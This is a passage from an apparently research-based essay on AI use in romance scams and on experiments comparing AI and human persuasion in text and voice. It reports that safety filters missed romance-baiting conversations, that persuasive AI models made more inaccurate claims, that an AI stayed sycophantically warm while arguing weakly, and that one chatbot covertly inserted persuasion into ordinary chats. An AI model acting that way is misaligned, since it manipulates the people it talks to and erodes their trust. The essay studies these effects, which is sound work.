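The second test concerned content filters, which developers use to screen messages for harmful material. The researchers had a language model write 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and the line, and checked them with three filters. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

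| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the romance-baiting messages that the filters had flagged and found that none of the flags concerned the scam. One filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. They therefore report a detection rate of zero.

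Two of the three filters screen for abuse and other harmful language rather than fraud. They also missed every tax scam, so their failure on romance-baiting is not very informative. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The romance-baiting conversations consisted of people being kind to each other, and they stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter that flagged them from single messages would also have to flag many real courtships.

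Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at the whole conversation for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investing. This is easier with text than with phone calls because text leaves a record. However, scammers move promising targets early to encrypted apps, where the platform can't read the messages. If a human specialist then takes over to ask for the money, the company supplying the language model may never see that part of the conversation.

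### Cheaper conversations and more targets

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) why fraudsters send emails that almost everyone recognises as a scam. His answer was that the absurd story is meant to put most people off, so that those who reply are mostly people who might pay. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but talking to the people who reply takes time, and a scammer loses money on everyone who replies and never pays.

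In a simplified version of Herley's model, a target is viable if they would eventually pay. Let *p* be the chance that a given kind of target is viable, *G* the profit from a viable one, and *C* the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Pursuing that kind of target is worthwhile when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

With invented figures of $10,000 for *G* and $500 for *C*, the scammer needs a chance of at least 4.8%, or about 1 in 21. If *C* falls to $5, a chance of 0.05% is enough, or about 1 in 2,000.

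To see the effect across a population, suppose 100,000 people answer a scammer's opening message, some eagerly, some politely and most curtly.

| First reply | People | Would eventually pay | Profit at $500 per conversation | Profit at $5 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1,000 | 100 | $0.55 million | $1.00 million |
| Polite | 9,000 | 90 | −$3.6 million | $0.86 million |
| Curt | 90,000 | 90 | −$44.1 million | $0.45 million |

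At $500 the scammer talks only to the eager group and defrauds 100 people. At $5 talking to everyone is profitable, and the number of victims rises to 280. The extra 180 are people the scammer would previously have left alone because they seemed too sensible or too busy to be worth the trouble. In this example the language model is no more persuasive than the person it replaces.

If scammers spent less on each conversation, they would no longer need an absurd story to drive away sceptics, so absurdity would become a less reliable warning sign. People who reply to scammers just to waste their time would also do less damage, because in Herley's model they hurt scammers by raising the cost of false leads.

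The model takes the profit per victim as fixed, but if specialists still handle the sinker, 280 victims need nearly three times as many specialists as 100 do. If more syndicates court the same people, each will also find fewer who still have savings and no suspicions. Costs may also have fallen less than one might think. In 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the forced labour of trafficked people was still cheaper than paying for a language model to do the same work, which was the main obstacle to full automation. The researchers expected this to change as language models became cheaper and governments raided more compounds.

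### AI in scams so far

Syndicates were already using language models to help their workers. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about this from late 2024 onwards, and all said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, used it to translate into languages they didn't speak, and had it rewrite their own drafts to sound like a rich professional. A few operations were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once. None of the insiders reported a scam run entirely by a program.

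In February 2026, the FBI warned that criminals were using generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale (Axios, *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day*, 2026). Two months later, the FBI published its first annual count of complaints that mention AI, which describes scammers using chat generators to create fake profiles and scripts, and investment scammers producing thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

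Only 626 of the 23,159 confidence and romance complaints (2.7%) mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million. The FBI also reports more than $5 million in losses, apparently included in that sum, from calls that use cloned voices rather than text to imitate a relative in distress. Investment fraud linked to AI cost far more, at $632 million.

Victims see less of the AI use than insiders do, which helps explain the gap between 2.7% of complaints and 34 out of 34 insiders. A victim who receives a fluent, affectionate message has no way of knowing that a worker copied it from ChatGPT. The FBI says of investment scams that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The complaints therefore give at best a poor lower limit, because victims can also suspect AI where there is none. The woman who warned Jean Booth about the photographs told her that Donnie was a bot. When the Associated Press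 texted a number linked to him, someone told the reporter to "piss off", but that doesn't settle whether a person or a bot had written the other messages.

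## How text lets AI deliver more argument per minute

Text conversations take little effort, so a scammer can court more people. Text also lets an AI say more to each person per minute, because software composes faster than anyone can type and most adults read faster than people usually talk. This advantage doesn't depend on missing nonverbal cues, and it would remain even if readers knew who was writing to them.

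Researchers use two measures of how much argument a persuader delivers. Throughput is the amount of content delivered per unit of time. Claim density, despite its name, is the total number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in one conversation.

### Debating champions against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a partner. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. They measured persuasion in percentage points on the rating scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

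| Human persuaders | Number | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

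AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions. They had also chosen the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. A tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. In that experiment, the AI's effect was 4.1 points larger than theirs.

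### Slowing the AI down

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds each time. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

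Typing limits how much argument a human can deliver. Conversations with a coached debater averaged 4.7 turns, with 59 words and a 110-second wait in each. The other person therefore spent more than eight minutes waiting for about 280 words, which take just over a minute to read. Conversations with the unrestricted AI averaged 6.5 turns and about 1,900 words, with almost no waiting.

Part of the AI's lead may therefore come from how slowly people type. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. The experiment slowed the human persuaders further by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for an answer. AI beat the experts at typed persuasion, but the contest might be closer if both sides spoke.

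The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which one removed the AI's lead. Other studies suggest that a short delay does little harm. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer.

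*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When heavy traffic slowed an answer down, there was no detectable effect on its votes, but visitors were less likely to ask a follow-up question. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Instant delivery seems, if anything, to make a text less convincing.

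The AI's shorter replies are therefore the more likely cause. But the longest wait Tan tested was 20 seconds, and waiting a minute and a half after every message is a different experience. A better test would add two more versions of the AI, one that sends long replies after 92 seconds and one that sends short replies immediately.

### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think higher throughput makes the AI more persuasive by letting it make more factual claims. Restricting throughput cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

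Across 13 conditions, which included both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 should help as much as going from 20 to 40.

This is a correlation between 13 averages, and the persuaders differed in much more than their number of claims. The slowed-down AI also fits the explanation poorly, because it made about 12 claims per conversation and only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five.

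Slowing the AI reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving of its claims. At that rate it should still have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the confidence interval, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters may have chosen better claims or fitted them better to the person they were talking to, or the restriction may have hurt the AI in some other way, perhaps through the long waits.

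*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, provides better evidence that factual content matters, because it randomly assigned AI models different persuasion strategies. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their experiences were also less persuasive than the instruction to use facts.

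Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the AI that was slowed down in 2026 would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. Each additional claim therefore probably adds less than the one before.

The 2025 study also compared having a conversation with an AI to reading a single 200-word message written by one. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, an advantage of about three points in each case. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about seven points. It took less than a minute to read, while the average conversation took nine minutes. The message was therefore far more persuasive per minute, and most of the AI's effect did not require a large amount of argument.

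It is also unclear why conversation did better. The AI could answer objections, but the conversations almost certainly contained far more than 200 words. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found static messages about as persuasive as conversations.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive cut its words from 1,226 to 588 per conversation and its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasion. If halving the number of claims lowers persuasion by 2.6 points, this cut should have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Facts and reasoning did matter. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to do without evidence or reasoned counterargument, compared with 11.6 points when it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without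 being told to persuade.

Instructing a model to focus on information doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same instruction as the 2025 study. In its second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became slightly more persuasive with the instruction, but GPT-5 became much less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 11 with the information instruction. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to act were more persuasive.

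These ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the AI made, so GPT-5 may have made many claims with the plain instruction too. The study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, on which many Americans already have firm views.

Length alone does not seem to be enough to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that the number of words people received from a chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted.

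### Do the claims have to be true?

In the experiments with debaters, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With 13 conditions, that difference is not strong evidence, but participants' ratings are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were associated as strongly as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

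The 2025 study found that the methods that made AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten with other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The model may have kept making claims after it ran out of good evidence.

Inaccuracy does not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling another model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive, but this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

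### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something non-political. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

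It isn't clear that delivering more argument per minute explains this result, because the experiment didn't test a slowed-down AI. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on every other persuasion technique the researchers asked about, such as helping people plan what they would do.

An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that factual claims were decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two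 effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight ways to get them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. If this holds more generally, delivering more argument per minute matters less to a scammer than to a political campaigner, because a scammer needs a payment rather than a change of opinion.

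The effects on opinion also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the debater experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

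Delivering many arguments quickly also depends on people wanting to talk about the subject for several minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that slipped arguments for a universal basic income into its conversations with users when it found an opening. The researchers estimated that this would shift a vote by one point, which was indistinguishable from no effect, whereas single, overt conversations had large effects.

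### Eight minutes of reading or thirteen of listening

An AI's arguments would take longer to deliver in speech than in text. In the debater experiments, 6.5 replies of 294 words make about 1,900 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. Brysbaert puts audiobooks at 140 to 180 words per minute and cites similar estimates for speech in general, so 150 is a reasonable figure for speech.

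| How the person receives the words | Words per minute | Time for 1,900 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reading | 175 | 11 minutes |
| Average reading | 238 | 8 minutes |
| Fast reading | 300 | 6 minutes |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 13 minutes |
| Fast speech that listeners can still follow | 270 | 7 minutes |

The last row comes from *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021), which tested reading and listening in the same people with matched texts. Comprehension held up when speech reached 270 words per minute and fell steeply at 315. The participants read at an average of 269, about the same speed as the fastest speech they could follow well. Ordinary speech is therefore slower than reading because of how people talk, and a synthetic voice could match reading speed.

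Listeners might not want AI to speak faster. Brysbaert cites a study that recommended 170 words per minute for radio news full of information and 190 for lighter items. In another study, comprehension of a formal lecture fell as soon as the researchers sped up the recording. An argument with 37 factual claims resembles a lecture more than small talk, so listeners may need a slower pace.

By a rough calculation, the AI might lose about 1.7 of the roughly 13 points it gained in text if it had to speak its argument in the time it takes to read it. Reading 1,900 words takes eight minutes, and an ordinary speaking voice could deliver about 1,200 words in that time. At the same ratio of claims to words, the AI would make about 23 claims instead of 37, and the estimated loss is 2.6 points per halving of claims. The true loss may well be smaller, because that rate overstated the effect of claims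 when the slowed-down AI faced the debaters. A listener who stayed for the full 13 minutes would hear every claim.

An AI that writes therefore has a far bigger speed advantage over people who type than over an AI that talks. Experiments on spoken AI persuasion can test this estimate directly, though speech differs from text in many ways besides speed.

### Can a reader resist better than a listener?

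Brysbaert notes that readers can set their own pace and reread a sentence they misunderstood, whereas listeners have little control over either. Readers can also copy a doubtful statistic into a search engine. A dense argument should therefore be easier to examine in writing.

Checking takes much longer than reading, however. If each claim takes one minute to check, a reader would need 37 minutes to check the 37 claims the AI made in a 14-minute conversation. Someone who checks three claims and finds them true may reasonably trust the other 34, but the argument could still depend on a false claim among them.

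The experiments with debaters also made it harder for participants to check claims. They could not copy or paste text, and the conversation ended if either side was inactive for four minutes. People at home can take as long as they like, so they may resist persuasion better than these participants did, provided they check what they read.

Interrupting is a defence that listeners have and readers lack. A listener who doubts the second claim can object before hearing the third, and the speaker then has to deal with the objection. A reader receives all 294 words before answering, and typing an answer takes effort. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the typical participant typed 68 words in total and received 757 from the chatbot. Because text speeds up the AI's argument but slows the person's replies, people may never type many of their objections.

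Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last as long. Months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effects faded more slowly, but there is no sign that they faded faster.

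The psychologist Tom Stafford welcomes these findings. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes him calling persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that if people respond to evidence, what they can be persuaded of will ultimately depend on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. He also doubts that many people give 14 minutes of sincere attention to an opposing view in daily life.

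Stafford is right that persuading people with facts is better than preying on their loneliness. But the difference between persuasion and manipulation depends on whether people can examine the reasons they are given. The participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the more claims an AI makes, the smaller the share anyone can check.

The number of claims AI makes per message may be rising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.01, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study, which used the same persuasion instructions. The most likely reason for the increase is that the 2026 study used a newer model.

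Chatbots also argue from evidence when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of ordinary requests for information or advice and compared the chatbots' answers with popular replies to similar questions on Reddit. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the chatbots' turns and 23% of the human replies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs may therefore get a well-organised case for one answer, and will probably read it less warily than a campaign leaflet.

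## Whether text persuades more than speech, video or meeting in person

The chance to reread should help most when an argument is hard to follow. The social psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly tested this in 1976. They gave students an easy or a difficult version of the same persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The difficult version persuaded students most in writing, and readers understood it better than listeners or viewers did. Students understood the easy version equally well in every medium, but it persuaded them most on video and least in writing.

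In 1983 Chaiken and Eagly varied how likeable the speaker was. A likeable speaker was more persuasive on tape than in writing, while an unlikeable one was more persuasive in writing. They argued that a voice or a face draws attention to the speaker, so listeners and viewers rely more on what they think of the person, and readers more on the arguments. This fits a finding by James Druckman, reported in *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?*, that people who watched the televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon judged the candidates by their personal traits more than people who only heard it did.

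No medium is best for every message. For chatbots, the two findings conflict. An argument with 37 factual claims is difficult, which favours text, but a company can give its chatbot whatever voice listeners like best, which favours speech. Difficult arguments may also lose less persuasiveness in speech than they did in 1976, because listeners can ask a talking chatbot to explain a hard point again, which students couldn't do with a tape.

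### Political videos and their transcripts

The largest comparison of video with text used political messages. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each message in a person's selection, they randomly assigned that person to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

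The researchers asked two kinds of question. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they asked people whether he had really said that public college should be free, and whether they agreed with him. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Comparison | Advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
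| Agreement with the message: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video was clearly better than a transcript at convincing people that something had happened, but only slightly better at changing what they thought about it. This held for every message, and video's largest advantage in winning agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief.

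"Minimal" is a fair description of 0.08 standard deviations, but the text also had very little effect. When the two effects are added together, the video advertisements moved people about twice as far as their transcripts did. But hardly anyone tries to persuade people with a transcript. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a proper article might do better, which would shrink video's advantage.

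Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, reports that the effects of both media lasted at least a few days. It also reports that political videos attract more attention than news articles on Facebook, although people in an experiment showed no consistent preference for video when they could choose.

### Getting someone to say yes

The channel seems to matter far more for getting someone to comply with a request than for changing a belief.

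In a 2017 paper, Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a survey. Everyone used the same script, but half asked by email and half in person. Asking in person worked 34 times as well, so even if every request made in person succeeded, only about 3% of the emails did. The people who sent emails had expected to do about as well as those who asked in person.

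In 2022 Roghanizad and Bohns also tested requests made by telephone and video call. Asking in person still worked best, and calls worked better than email. People again underestimated how much the channel mattered.

These requests contained almost no argument, so the results are weak evidence on whether speech makes reasons more convincing. Refusing someone in person is awkward, whereas you can ignore an email without deciding to. A stranger's email with a link in it also looks like a scam. A romance scammer gets around both problems by spending months becoming someone the victim would feel bad about refusing.

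Someone talking to a chatbot usually started the conversation, so the chatbot's requests are harder to overlook than a stranger's email. Typed conversations with AI have persuaded people to sign petitions and give to charity (see the previous section). It is an open question whether people would find it more awkward to refuse a machine's spoken request than a typed one, but it would be unwise to assume that they wouldn't.

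There is little evidence on longer-lasting behaviour. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a trial of online advice on preventing obesity among Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, both versions reduced the calories people consumed from food, but only the video version also lowered their body mass index. The researchers conclude that video did better, but two versions may not differ significantly from each other even when only one has a significant effect.

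### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

Most experiments on AI persuasion have used text. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken conversation instead, with 616 people in Britain. Each person rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far) at the start and end of the experiment. In between, 452 of them talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and could interrupt it. The other 164 recorded a short statement of their own views, so the researchers could account for the effect of simply thinking about the question.

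The researchers told the AI to maintain one of the two positions "if tenable", or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone.

| The AI's position | People | Shift compared with the control group | AI cited evidence | AI engaged with the person's own reasons | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 151 | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Too far | 137 | 0.38 toward "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |
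| None | 164 | 0.37 toward "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |

People moved toward whichever position the AI argued for, but two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved toward that view when the AI had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased that way, though they acknowledge that there may just be fewer widely accepted arguments for the other side. When the AI argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged more and changed the subject more often. It addressed the reasons given by only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

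The researchers checked a different language model's judgments against their own on a sample, then used it to classify the transcripts. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the AI reinforced the person's opinion and avoided seriously challenging it, even if it nominally disagreed. People in sycophantic conversations felt better afterwards, by 1.9 points on an 11-point scale, and found the conversation more persuasive, by 1.7 points. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed.

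That last result is less certain than it sounds. By the published percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The estimated association was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.4, so sycophancy could have made as much difference as the entire shift toward "too far". Also, if the researchers used the raw opinion scale here, as they did for the main result, opposite effects could have cancelled out, because sycophancy that helped the AI argue both positions would lower the ratings in one group and raise them in the other.

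The finding about people's impressions is stronger. The three groups rated their conversations about equally persuasive, even though their opinions had moved by quite different amounts. The "poker face" of the title refers to the AI staying warm and agreeable when its arguments get worse. A company will therefore learn little by asking users whether its chatbot is influencing them.

These results don't show whether voice persuades more or less than text, because the experiment had no condition in which people typed to the same AI about the same question. Frantzi and colleagues write that the persuasive effects found in text "persist" in voice, which is true only in the sense that talking to the AI changed opinions.

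The voice AI's results are hard to compare with those of the typed AIs in the 2025 study of British policy issues, because the topic, the instructions and the control group all differed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the voice AI's shift of 0.96 would be 9.6 points, but its shift for the other position was only 3.8 points. The typed AIs moved people 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

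The spoken conversations also contained fewer words, averaging about 1,310 from both speakers combined, whereas the AI that beat the debating champions delivered about 1,900 by itself. The researchers had limited each spoken reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words. Perhaps the voice made up for the lower word count, or perhaps extra words add little persuasive effect on a topic like feminism.

### OpenAI's voice tests and a small audio group

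OpenAI tested spoken persuasion before it released GPT-4o's voice mode. Its safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o system card* (2024), rates the persuasion risk as low for voice and barely medium for text. The ratings come from different tests, so they don't show that text is more persuasive. For text, OpenAI compared the AI's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. The AI did better than the writers in three of twelve comparisons and no better overall. For voice, OpenAI compared the AI with human speakers in a test with more than 3,800 participants, and measured which political party they preferred.

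| What people heard | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Conversation with the AI | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Recording of a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| Recording of the AI | 6.08% | −0.72% |

Human speakers beat the AI here, whereas the debating champions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost to AI when both sides typed. Typing may have held the champions back, but the typed contests also took place more than a year later, and the improvement in the models by then could explain the reversal just as well.

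A newer experiment included both text and audio. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views on claims such as "social media are making people stupid". Both the 32 people who typed and the 24 who used audio moved further towards GPT-5's position than people who discussed an unrelated topic. Moore and colleagues did not set out to compare the text and audio groups, and with so few people they would probably have missed any difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The difference between video and text in Wittenberg's experiments was about a tenth of a standard deviation. The audio group also saw a transcript of the conversation.

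### The same machine, typed or spoken

Very few experiments have randomly assigned people to type or talk with the same AI persuader, and Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence "sparse". Most of it comes from marketing, where the aim is to sell something rather than to change a political view.

In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used a virtual assistant by text, by voice, or by voice with the conversation also shown on screen. People thought the text assistant seemed more human, though the researchers had expected the voice to. Seeing the assistant as more human went with a better opinion of the brand and more interest in buying. Listening also took more mental effort, which seems to have made people more aware that someone was trying to sell them something.

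In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), an assistant recommended a camera to 212 people by text or voice. People liked the brand more after hearing the recommendation than after reading it when the voice's intonation fitted which information was new and which the listener already knew. They also found this voice more human and felt it was speaking to them personally.

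In both experiments, people responded better to whichever assistant seemed more human. In the first this was the text assistant, because the voice wasn't good enough, and in the second it was the improved voice. If this explains why the results differ, studies from a few years ago will underestimate the effect of today's synthetic voices. But liking a camera brand is very different from changing one's mind about immigration, so these findings may not apply to political persuasion.

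Seeming human doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes people who resisted a typed chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories because they thought it naive or gullible, which are human failings. A voice might make a chatbot sound wiser, or more like a gullible person. The device also matters. *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo) reports an experiment in which people worried most about security when a recommendation came from a smart speaker.

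Other studies compare text with speech or video but change the persuader as well. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* compares a voice assistant with written customer reviews. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some of the 5,198 participants typed with a chatbot that argued for immigration, while others watched a human persuasion video that had worked especially well in earlier research. The two had about the same effect, both immediately and five weeks later. This result could help a campaign choose between a chatbot and a video, but the two differ in too many ways to show what text contributes.

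Researchers can compare text with speech by randomly assigning people to one or the other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did this with ChatGPT over four weeks, but it studied well-being and attachment, which the next section covers, rather than persuasion.

### An experiment to separate words from cues

To separate the effect of missing vocal cues from that of extra words, researchers could have people discuss one policy proposal with the same AI, and randomly decide whether each person reads its replies or hears them. The AI would deliver about 1,200 words to half of each group and about 1,900 to the other half. At ordinary reading and speaking speeds, its side of the conversation would take this long:

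| | 1,200 words | 1,900 words |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Voice | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |

A simpler experiment would give everyone eight minutes to read or listen, but its result would be ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can read 1,900 words in that time or hear 1,200, and that 1,900 words move them 12 points and 1,200 words move them 10, in either medium. Text would then lead by two points only because it delivered more words. The result would be the same if text moved people 12 points and voice 10, regardless of word count. The other two groups are needed to distinguish these cases because they allow comparisons at equal word counts. In those comparisons, text and voice would tie in the first case, and text would still lead by two points in the second.

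Listening to the voice takes longer than reading the same words, so a difference between groups with equal word counts could still come from the pace. A fifth group could read text that appears on the screen at the speed of the voice. Pace is the more likely explanation if these readers respond like the listeners, and the voice is more likely if they respond like the other readers.

Participants should all reply in the same way, perhaps by speaking into a microphone, because typing may discourage objections. The voice groups should not see a transcript.

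Asking for people's opinions after every reply, as Moore and colleagues did, would also help. In their data, about half the people barely changed their opinions, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. If that is typical, the last 700 words of a 1,900-word argument may add very little. At the end, the AI could ask for a small real donation, since a voice might increase compliance more than it changes opinions.

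The four main groups would need about 3,100 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between text and voice of 0.1 standard deviations, about the same as the difference between text and video. Testing whether extra words help text more than they help voice would take about four times as many people, if that difference is also 0.1. Both samples would be far smaller than the one in the 2025 study of British policy issues.

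## Attachment to chatbots: text and voice compared

Attachments usually take longer to form than changes of opinion. In the most direct test of whether text or voice makes people more attached to a chatbot, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to type or talk to ChatGPT for 28 days. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also describes the trial and separately examines how ChatGPT's ordinary users behave.

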